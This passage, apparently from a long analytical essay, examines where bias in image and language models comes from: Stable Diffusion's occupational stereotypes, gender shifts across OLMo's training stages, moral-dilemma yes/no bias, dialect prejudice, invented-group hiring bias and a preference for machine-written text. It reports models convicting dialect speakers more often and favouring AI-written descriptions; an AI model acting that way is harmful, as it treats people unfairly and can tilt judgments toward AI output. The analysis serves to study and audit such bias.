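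This is a good answer to the charge that training made the stereotypes worse, but a poor one to complaints about the product. Stability AI trained its model on descriptive captions and then offered it to people who type a few words. A sentence about an engineer can leave the engineer's sex open, but a picture usually can't, so the model has to fill in what the prompt omits. A developer knows this before releasing the model, so the result was foreseeable in general terms in 2022. It was foreseeable in detail after Bianchi, Luccioni and Bloomberg published their findings.

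Users cannot always correct the result by changing the prompt. Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person" and still got mostly people with darker skin. Prompts for an African man with a "fancy house" or a "mansion" kept producing a simple hut or a damaged building. Bianchi and colleagues argue that ordinary users cannot be as careful with their prompts as researchers are. Someone who generates only one picture of an engineer also cannot tell from it that the other 99 would have shown men.

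The developer, by contrast, has several remedies. Seshadri and colleagues recommend that people who prepare training data consider how users write prompts, and suggest rewriting captions to match. If a developer deleted the gender cues from a random half of the captions that have them, women's share of the pictures with neutral captions would rise from about 9% to about 14%. It could not rise above 17.6%, their share of the whole sample, unless the developer used different pictures or deliberately diversified the output. Kim and colleagues' change to the empty prompt needs no retraining, and it cut the variation in FLUX.2's pictures from 15.9 points to 8.4 with almost no loss of quality.

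A harder objection is that no proportion is obviously correct. For engineers, a developer could aim for the 10% found in the neutral captions, the 16% in the American workforce, the 25% in all captions, or an even split, and each choice has its critics. But a developer that leaves the captions alone is also choosing a proportion, the 10%, and it may have reasons to prefer that figure.

Responsibility is also divided. Bloomberg quotes Luccioni asking whether it lies with the dataset's providers, those who train the model or those who create the pictures. LAION's organisers used a program to collect links, without human curation. Stability AI decided to use the collection, and whoever runs the software sets the guidance and the steps. The design company Canva offered Stable Diffusion to 125 million users and was preparing its own "de-biased" version. Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 further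 models that other developers had built on Stable Diffusion, and found that the diversity of their pictures depended on how each developer had adapted it. A company like Canva can't change LAION, but it can test the product, change the settings or pick another model. Ideogram's results suggest that picking another model would have made a difference, because its users typed the same kind of short prompt and got men and women in roughly the proportions of the Finnish workforce.

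## Gender and occupation in OLMo, a model with public training data

Like an image generator, a language model has to fill in a person's sex when the user doesn't specify it. A story about an engineer, for example, will eventually need a name or a pronoun. People outside the company can't compare the output of most commercial models with the training data, so early tests compared it with labour statistics instead.

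*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested four models on ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", asking who was late. Each of 15 sentences came in four versions, with the jobs in either order and with "he" or "she". The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". The models mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time. Their choices matched people's ratings of how male or female a job seems more closely than they matched US employment figures. For sentences with "she", the choices were more stereotyped than either the ratings or the employment figures.

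A forced choice produces some of this exaggeration by itself. Suppose women are 40% of doctors and 90% of nurses, and the doctor and the nurse are equally likely to be the late one. The probability that "she" refers to the nurse is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, but a model that always gives the more likely answer names the nurse every time. Kotek and colleagues attribute the pattern to imbalanced training data, but they measured only the models' answers.

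OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes the missing comparison between training data and output possible. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which included the whole pretraining corpus (Dolma), more than 500 copies of the models saved during training, and tools that show which text a model had seen at each step. The institute also publishes its post-training data and the model after each stage. Researchers can therefore count how often a pattern appears in the data and in the output of each saved model, and see where the frequency changes.

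### The first OLMo and its corpus

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) drew 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words, such as "she" and "him", in the sentences that named the occupation. Female words were in the majority for only 28 occupations, with "homemaker" the highest at 84.8%. Women were less represented in Dolma than in the American workforce.

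They then tested three versions of OLMo 7B: a base model with only pretraining, an SFT model that also had supervised fine-tuning, and an Instruct model that had both plus preference training. Each version received 23 prompts per occupation, some neutral and others describing a competent or incompetent worker, under four sampling settings. The researchers collected 50 answers to each prompt under each setting, for a total of more than three million texts. They counted a text as male or female only if it contained words for one gender alone, and discarded the rest.

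The first measure subtracts women's share in Dolma from women's share in the output for each occupation, then averages the differences. A negative result means that, on average, the model wrote about women less often than Dolma does. Because men are the majority for most occupations in Dolma, a negative result usually also means that the model amplified the imbalance. The second measure is the average distance from an even split between men and women, regardless of which group is the majority.

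| | Dolma | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share compared with Dolma (percentage points) | – | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Average distance from an even split (percentage points) | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |

The Instruct model's output is as far from an even gender split as the corpus is, but often in the opposite direction. In Dolma, women made up about 19% of architects and engineers, 31 points below an even split. Their share in the Instruct model's output was 51 points higher, at about 70%. Someone who measured only the distance from an even split would conclude that the model reflects its corpus.

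The averages do not quite match the paper's breakdown by sector, where the simple mean for the Instruct model is 33 points rather than 27. But the direction is clear, because women's share fell below Dolma's in 21 of 22 sectors with the base model and rose above it in all 22 with the Instruct model. It rose least in installation and repair (7 points) and construction (10 points), so the jobs people think of as men's stayed the most male.

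The base model's 8.5 points are less reliable than they look, because Thaler and colleagues counted gender differently in the corpus and in the output. In Dolma, a sentence such as "The nurse phoned her husband" counts once for each gender, although the nurse is a woman. In the output, they excluded texts that contained words for both genders. Suppose that 20 of 100 sentences about engineers concern women, and that one sentence in ten also contains a word for the other gender. The corpus then yields 28 female words out of 110, or about 25%. A model that copied these sentences perfectly would score 20% after the mixed texts were excluded, and the five-point difference would look like amplification.

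The comparison also uses every sampled sentence that names the job, whether or not it resembles the prompt. In Stable Diffusion, matching the captions to the prompts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification, but nobody has tried the equivalent for OLMo. Sampling may also contribute, since three of the four settings favour likely words. Thaler and colleagues report that settings and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But most of that variation is between occupations, from homemakers to carpenters, so a setting could move every occupation by a few points and still explain very little of it.

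The change of almost 36 points from the base model to the Instruct model is far too large for these explanations to account for, but the prompts also changed. The base model continued fragments such as "On a typical day, the engineer", while the SFT and Instruct models were asked to describe a specific person. Only the SFT and Instruct models can be compared directly, because they answered the same prompts, and women's share was 16.6 points higher after preference training.

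The preference data offers a likely reason. OLMo's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the one marked as better relative to the other. In this dataset, male words outnumbered female words in both sets of answers, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. A model that imitated the accepted answers would still write more about men. DPO, however, trains the model on the difference between the two sets, and because the accepted answers were less skewed towards men, it can push the model towards writing about women.

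### OLMo 3 after each stage

A newer version, OLMo 3 7B, shows a similar shift, but from a surprising starting point. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted it to write short life stories of fictional workers in 15 occupations. They tested the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to maths problems. They varied whether the worker had a university degree and sampled at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. The prompt stated the worker's gender for half of the 19,200 stories. For the other half it did not, and a second language model labelled the worker in each story as male, female or neither.

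The results for the second half are odds ratios. The odds of a woman are the number of stories about women divided by the number about men, and an odds ratio of 2 means these odds have doubled. The table gives the ratio for each stage relative to the base model, with its 95% confidence interval, and converts it into percentages for two starting points.

| Stage | Odds ratio | 95% interval | If the base model wrote 50% women | If the base model wrote 10% women |
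|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 26% |

For the last row, even odds of 1 become 3.14, a probability of about 76% (3.14 / (1 + 3.14)). Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady rise through the stages. The rise over the base model is well established, but the later steps are small and their intervals overlap widely. On the regression's logarithmic scale, nearly three quarters of the total shift had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

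Occupation mattered much more than training stage. The odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If the base model made half of its artists women, these ratios imply that fewer than 1% of its carpenters were women, and that post-training as a whole raised this to about 2%. Post-training increased the share of women across occupations but left the ranking of occupations mostly unchanged. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning, which is true here of the ranking but not of the overall share of women.

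Temperature had a surprisingly large effect. The reported odds ratio of 0.71 per standard deviation implies that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplies the odds of a woman by about 2.6, slightly more than supervised fine-tuning did. This would be expected if women were already the likelier choice in most of these stories, since lowering the temperature makes the likelier choice even more likely. Every stage used the same four temperatures, so temperature cannot explain the differences between stages.

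The researchers measured how varied the stories' content was when the prompt stated the character's gender. In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made stories about men considerably more varied, while stories about women gained little or nothing. As a result, stories about women were less varied after every later stage, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Counting female characters would not reveal this reversal. The difference did not appear when the model chose the gender itself.

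### What moved the odds

Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the 2.1 million or so examples used for supervised fine-tuning. These contain 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. Where they mention one of the 15 occupations, the worker is usually male, except in caring and secretarial jobs. The surplus of female words seems far too small to more than double the odds of a woman, and the mostly male workers would be expected to lower those odds. The researchers conclude that neither statistic accounts for the shift.

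That is true of the two statistics, but it does not rule out the dataset as the cause. The paper's appendix shows that the occupation count covered the users' side of each example, whereas supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the answers. The engineers mentioned in the requests could be mostly male, while those made up in the answers are female.

The total word count has a different weakness, which the Stable Diffusion captions also illustrate. A model asked for a story about a worker draws mainly on similar examples, but most of this dataset is other material, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Suppose that stories about workers contain 6% of all the gendered words, that 80% of the gendered words in those stories are female, and that the rest of the dataset is evenly split. Female words would then make up 51.8% of the total, about 7.5% more than male words. A dataset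 could therefore strongly favor women in the relevant examples and still have almost the same overall count as the real one. Nobody has published the count for those examples.

The audit also missed a dataset. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers began the Instruct model's supervised fine-tuning from a version they had already fine-tuned to reason step by step, rather than from the base model, because this improved its scores. The first row of the table therefore includes the effect of that earlier training and its data.

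Other chatbots wrote many of the answers in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. The developers replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so OLMo 3 learned partly by imitating a commercial product. Chatbots seem to write about women more often than about men. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that in stories by several language models, women were more than 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, and men in only 5. If GPT-4.1 follows the same pattern, OLMo 3 may be reflecting its fine-tuning data, with the distortion coming from whatever training OpenAI gave GPT-4.1.

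Preference data could explain some of the later rise. For many of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers took the better answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the worse one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3 0.6B, without judging each pair. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this is risky. If a trait appears in a share p of the larger model's answers and a share r of the smaller one's, then someone who looked only at the trait could pick out the preferred answer with an accuracy of

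½ + ½ × |p − r|

For example, if the larger model made 70% of its characters women and the smaller one 50%, the accuracy would be 60%. DPO would then reward female characters even though nobody had judged them better, and adding more pairs from the same two models would not average out the effect.

Curci and colleagues tested the consequences on a small earlier OLMo model. Preference data from many models raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. They attribute this to the model learning the generators' stylistic quirks. They did not look at gender, and OLMo 3's developers also added pairs judged by a GPT model. DPO data cannot explain the largest part of the shift in OLMo 3, which happened earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. But in OLMo 7B, preference training accounted for more of the rise above Dolma than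 supervised fine-tuning did.

The prompts are a more serious problem for the first step. All versions received nearly the same description, including a request to fill in details such as name and gender, but the base model's prompt ended with the opening words of a story, "The carpenter is", while the later versions were instructed to write one. A story that already begins with "The carpenter" may continue differently from one that the model can open with a woman's name. The prompt changed at the same step where the odds changed most. Giving the later versions the base model's prompt, which they could also continue, would separate the effect of the prompt from that of training. The prompts were identical from supervised fine-tuning onwards, so the change of prompt cannot explain the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14.

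Errors by the labelling model are a weaker explanation. When the prompt stated the character's gender, the model's label was correct 90.5% of the time, "neither" 4.0% of the time and the opposite gender 5.5% of the time. If it mistook women for men as often as men for women, the errors would pull all the percentages towards 50% and make the shift look smaller. To create the shift, the errors would have to favour women much more in the later versions' stories than in the base model's. This is possible, because Gadhia and colleagues give the error rate only for all versions together, but an error rate of 5.5% can hardly produce a rise from 50% to 76%. Labelling errors matter more for carpenters, where a few mislabelled men could outnumber the real women.

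*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) gives another reason not to treat the later training stages as very important. It tracks a small OLMo 2 model's scores on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype. A score of 0.5 would show no preference. On the gender items, the model scored 0.647 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.659 after DPO and 0.650 near the end of training. CrowS-Pairs doesn't measure who appears in a story, so both results can be right. A model can write about many more women and still assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

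### Corpus or workforce

The verdict on OLMo depends on both the stage and the baseline.

| Version | Compared with its training data | Compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B base | Fewer women than in Dolma | Fewer women in most occupations |
| OLMo 7B SFT | More women than in Dolma | Closer to the workforce |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Many more women than in Dolma | Too many women in most occupations |
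| OLMo 3 base | Not measured | Too many women in nearly all of 84 occupations |
| OLMo 3 after post-training | More women than the fine-tuning counts suggest | Too many women, except in the most male jobs |

"Too many" here means only a higher share than in the workforce, which Gadhia and colleagues say they do not regard as a target.

Unexpectedly, OLMo 7B's base model wrote about too few women relative to their share of the workforce, while OLMo 3's wrote about too many. The two studies used different prompts, and those for OLMo 3 explicitly invited the model to choose a gender. The training data also differed. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning late in OLMo 3's base training, to prepare the model for post-training. OLMo 3's base model therefore reflects more than what people wrote on the web, and a comparison that uses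 it as the starting point may miss part of the effect of instruction and reasoning data.

Compared with the workforce, the same post-training shift counts as damping, reversal or amplification depending on the job. With an odds ratio of 3.14, a model that wrote 10% of its engineers as women would write 26% as women after post-training, which is damping because the male majority shrinks. Where most workers are men but most characters are women, the shift is a reversal. For nurses, the same odds ratio would raise the share of women from 90% to nearly 97%, which amplifies the stereotype. Someone who welcomes the change for engineers as a correction also has to accept the change for nurses, since both come from the same shift.

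These results are evidence against the claim that a chatbot's picture of working life simply mirrors the web. The base version of OLMo 7B mirrors it fairly closely, but the version people would talk to had moved a long way from it because of the Allen Institute's decisions about which answers to imitate and which to prefer. Nothing in the institute's account suggests that it set out to increase the number of women. Ettinger and colleagues describe choosing the final version of OLMo 3 Instruct by its benchmark scores, the length of its answers and informal trials.

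There is no known way to train a model towards a chosen share of women, so a developer can hardly be blamed for missing an exact figure, but it can still check the result. Checking takes little computing power, since Gadhia and colleagues ran each version of the model on a single consumer graphics card. Finding the cause would take more, because someone would have to repeat the fine-tuning with, say, the answers about workers removed or rebalanced. Any group with enough computing power can do that for OLMo, because its data and training code are public, but only OpenAI can do it for GPT-4.1, whose answers OLMo 3 learned to imitate.

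## Moral dilemmas and dialect prejudice in models and in people

Psychologists who study language models usually give models and people the same questions and compare their answers, without examining the training data. These experiments often find that models show familiar human biases more strongly than people do, and some psychologists conclude that models amplify bias rather than reflect it.

### The case for amplification

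Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that bias in AI is "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". They say that biases in models' output are typically larger than those in the training data and in the people who wrote it. They also say that models have biases the data lacks, such as a preference for machine-written text and prejudices about groups that researchers made up, and that many biases get worse with each generation of models. They therefore reject the view that models only mirror their data and that cleaner data would solve the problem.

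They cite five studies for the first of these claims. One, by Bianchi and colleagues on Stable Diffusion, used American labour statistics as its baseline. Two others, on moral dilemmas and on dialect, compare models with people. None of the three measured the training data, so they can't show that models exaggerate it.

### Inaction and the word "no"

In the first experiment of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), 285 people from a representative American sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1) answered 22 questions. Thirteen were dilemmas in which the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models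 were more altruistic than people in the group problems and more inclined to do nothing in the moral dilemmas.

People also tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. To detect it, researchers need two versions of a dilemma in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injured deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer out of its misery if you give the word. In the other, the friend is about to do so unless you intervene. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end will give the word in the first version and let the friend go ahead in the second. Someone who does nothing in both versions prefers inaction, whatever happens to the deer.

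According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people in the study chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. Averaged over both cases, the models look about 25 percentage points more altruistic than people, but all of that difference comes from the cases in which altruism required no action.

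A second experiment, with 474 people, also found a bias in most of the models toward answering "no" however the question was worded. Such a model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay in the meeting. In a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models.

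The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not explain the biases. Centaur was trained on what people did in experiments, whereas the chatbot was trained to give answers that its developer and users considered good.

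If this is right, it is misleading to say that Llama "amplifies human bias", because post-training introduced its omission bias rather than strengthening one from the pretraining text. The bias happens to point the same way as people's. Meta, Llama's developer, would then be more responsible for it than if the model had only reflected its training data. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and a base model that guessed at random would show neither bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a causal experiment to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and chance on cognitive biases. It traces the biases to pretraining and gives fine-tuning a secondary role.

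It is also unclear how much of the bias concerns morality. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and collected 1.35 million answers. A model's "no" may reflect a bias towards the word, its position among the options, or the verdict. Huang separated these by asking whether the model approved or opposed, swapping the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the maximum. The word accounted for 0.70 and its position for 0.21. With neutral labels, Sonnet showed no detectable preference for either verdict.

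Most of the models also answered in their own words, and a second model recorded which course each had chosen. These choices agreed well with the same models' ratings on graded scales. So at least some models respond to a dilemma fairly consistently across these two formats, but a yes-or-no question distorts their answers. This distortion is a serious fault in a chatbot that people ask for yes-or-no advice, but it is different from an exaggerated human reluctance to act.

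The same problem affects Lee and colleagues' larger test of omission bias. In all 218 scenarios, doing nothing means answering "no" in both versions, so a model biased toward answering "no" would appear to prefer inaction. Across eight models, the share of scenarios with two "no" answers ranged from 6% to 55%.

Neither study fits the claim that bias grows with each generation of models. Huang found that neither release date nor size predicted a model's pattern of biases. Lee and colleagues compared a small and a large model in each of three families, and the large model had less omission bias in every family. In Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% for the small model and 11% for the large one.

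### Prejudice against a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models, the newest of which was GPT-4. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". It put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy".

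The human baseline came from the Princeton Trilogy and a later follow-up, in which Americans picked the five adjectives that best described an ethnic group. The answers about African Americans grew more favourable between 1933 and 2012. The adjectives that models linked to the dialect were closest to the 1933 answers and even less favourable. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, most of the models produced adjectives more favourable than the ones people chose in 2012.

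African American English also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

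Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. But the result is consistent with *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also found that models could pass explicit tests of social bias and still show implicit biases.

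Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite the dialect study as evidence of amplification, but the study itself attributes its result to the training data. According to the study, the web contains parodies of African American English as well as plenty of open racism. Developers filter out much of the open racism and train models not to express the rest, but they take no comparable measures against dialect prejudice. On this account, models reflect the covert prejudice in their data, while developers have reduced the overt kind.

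The comparison with the Princeton studies is also loose, because those participants described a group, while the models described the writer of a particular tweet. Earlier experiments cited by Hofmann and colleagues found that listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less educated when he used African American English. People shown the same tweets might therefore be as harsh as the models. Ranking adjectives is also weak evidence of how strong a prejudice is. "Lazy" would come first even if it became only 5% more likely after the dialect version, as long as no other adjective shifted more. The gaps of 5 to 7 points in the imaginary trials are better evidence of strength, but there are no human results to compare them with.

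More recent models show the same prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model on the same pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, and again gave the African American English versions worse ratings. The gap widened when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. It also widened when the prompt named the dialect, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to the earlier result. But Hofmann and colleagues tested overt prejudice by asking models about African Americans without showing them any text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues added a label to a tweet that the model was already rating.

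Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for several traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but did so less reliably when it was given both together. Developers therefore have at least a partial remedy.

### Invented groups and machine-written text

Bias about invented groups seems to be the clearest case of bias that training data can't explain. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models played a hiring game designed for people. Over 40 rounds, the player fills jobs in an imaginary city, each time choosing among four candidates, one from each of four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. After each choice, the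 player learns whether the hire succeeded. The player isn't told that every candidate has a 90% chance of success at every job.

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly players sorted the groups into different classes of job. With p as the share of a group's hires that went to each class,

stratification = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ p × log₂ p)

The score is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0, because a few dozen hires rarely divide evenly. People scored 0.84 and the leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, which means a typical group worked in the equivalent of about 2.2 classes under human managers and 1.5 under the models. Newer and larger models sorted groups more strongly than their predecessors, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku. These results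 are good evidence that bias grows, at least in this game.

The particular prejudices cannot have come from the training data, because the groups are fictional and the jobs each group ended up in varied from run to run about as much for models as for people. But the models may have learned from that data the habit of generalising from very little evidence, which a player shows by hiring one Tufa doctor successfully and then continuing to hire Tufa doctors. People in the same game do this too. Human-written text is presumably full of such generalisations, and pretraining rewards a model for continuing whatever pattern is in its context. The habit is stronger in the models than in human players, but nobody has measured how strong it is in the data.

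The habit also doesn't lower the player's success rate here, since no group is better than another and nine hires in ten succeed. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, models tried more groups and sorted them less. The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the player hired from the same group for the same class of job. With the bonus, almost all the models except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would. Asking the models to be fair helped much less.

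Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) report the other supposedly new bias in *AI–AI bias*. They had models choose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films. Both descriptions were of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a model, and each pair appeared in both orders. The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the machine-written description.

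| Item | Writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

For papers and films described by GPT-4, the models had the same preference as people, but a stronger one. For products, the models seem to have had the opposite preference to people. However, the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call these figures preliminary.

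Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that this bias can be traced to training data. Laurito and colleagues leave its source open, but suggest that human prose may carry traces of the writer's class or nationality that trigger ordinary social biases, which machine-written prose would avoid. Post-training could also be the source, because a model that has learned to write in the style that raters reward may favour that style when it judges. Either way, a model could acquire the preference without any training text that praises AI.

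### What people say and what they write

The main objection to using people as the baseline for amplification is that survey answers are not training data. A survey counts each respondent once, while a collection of web pages gives more weight to people who write more. Suppose one person in ten despises the speakers of some dialect, and these people write about them ten times as often as everyone else. They produce 10 of every 19 texts on the subject, or 53%. A model that reflected those texts exactly would express contempt 53% of the time, and compared with a survey figure of 10%, it would seem to amplify contempt about fivefold.

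Old books, anonymous forums and parodies all widen the gap between what people write and what they would tell an interviewer. The effect could be large for African American English because models are trained on so little of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, so even a modest number of parodies could be a large part of that. The same paper notes that reward models, the scoring models used in preference training, often rate text in the dialect lower, so post-training may add to the prejudice.

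Marin-Llobet and colleagues could reply that a model that convicts a defendant because of dialect does the same harm even if the web is just as prejudiced. But their argument against cleaner data depends on comparing models with the data they were trained on. If models exaggerate people's survey answers but not their writing, cleaner data might work rather well.

Researchers could fix the human baseline by having people judge the same tweets under the same instructions as the model. For a model with public training data, such as OLMo, they could also collect the passages that quote or describe speakers of the dialect, have readers rate how contemptuous the passages are, and compare the ratings with the model's judgments at each stage of training. If the base model is no harsher than the passages, it reflects them, and if only the finished chatbot is harsher, post-training is responsible.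 A stronger test would be to remove the parodies, retrain the model and see whether the prejudice shrinks.

*Bias of AI-generated content* gave seven models the headlines of 8,629 articles from The New York Times and Reuters and compared the stories they wrote with the originals. Every model showed substantial gender and racial bias relative to the journalists. The articles provide a baseline of written text, but the two organisations are more careful than most of the web, so a model that reflected the whole web would also differ from them.

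In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with post-training did. Here post-training seems to have reduced a human bias, whereas in Cheung and colleagues' Llama it introduced one.

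### A bias registry and shared liability

Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public registry in which independent auditors would record how each model performs on a shared set of tests, including indirect ones like the dialect test. They do not ask developers to remove all bias, which they consider unrealistic. Their enforcement measures come from other industries. Each new model would have to be no more biased than the one before, much as new refrigerators must meet a gradually tightened energy standard. Regulators could bar a badly biased model from high-stakes uses, or tax its developer according to how biased the model is and how much it is used. Developers would also share liability with users, and would bear more of it if they had failed to disclose a bias. The commentary discloses that Lehr owns shares in Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models,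 and states that Cangrade did not fund the commentary.

Comparing each model with its predecessor requires neither a human baseline nor the training data, but it does require a stable measure, which Huang's results show is hard to obtain. A common check is to ask a question both ways round and look for contradictions. On that check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the worst model in Huang's test and GPT-5.6-Luna was among the best. Yet Luna had the strongest tendency of any model to give an affirmative verdict, which the check cannot detect. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. The tax a developer owes should not depend on a measure that changes with such labels.

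The choice of questions also affects how much bias a test finds. Lee and colleagues kept the scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the average rate of omission bias was 30% on those, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all their scenarios. Wu and colleagues note that newer models do better on standard bias benchmarks but worse in the hiring game, so a rule against getting worse would have to specify which result counts. Auditors could reduce these problems by using several formats and publishing the spread of results, but a tax or a ban needs a single threshold.

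Someone must also decide which tendencies are faults. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people often rely on cognitive biases successfully, and that removing them from a model is itself an ethical choice. Few would defend harsher sentences for people who speak a certain dialect, but many moral philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and on their view some preference for inaction is correct.

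Shared liability is easier to defend, and it does not depend on whether models reflect or amplify. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare the developer to a manufacturer of mouldy drywall, who shares liability with the builder. The manufacturer would be liable whether the mould arrived with the raw materials or grew in the factory. The comparison suits dialect prejudice, which is in the product before anyone uses it and is hard for users to notice. It suits the hiring game less well, because that prejudice forms during use, and the employer who sets the goal can largely prevent it by rewarding variety. Even so, employers should not bear all the liability. In hiring experiments cited in the commentary, people who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme.

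## Goblins and lighthouse keepers in chatbot prose

Researchers still disagree about where dialect prejudice comes from, but the history of two sillier habits is better documented. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins unusually often, and chatbots from several companies keep writing stories about lighthouse keepers, many of them called Elias. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that the immediate context hardly calls for. A fantasy novelist has good reason to write "goblin" often, so a word counts as a tic only if it is more common than in comparable writing.

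### OpenAI's investigation

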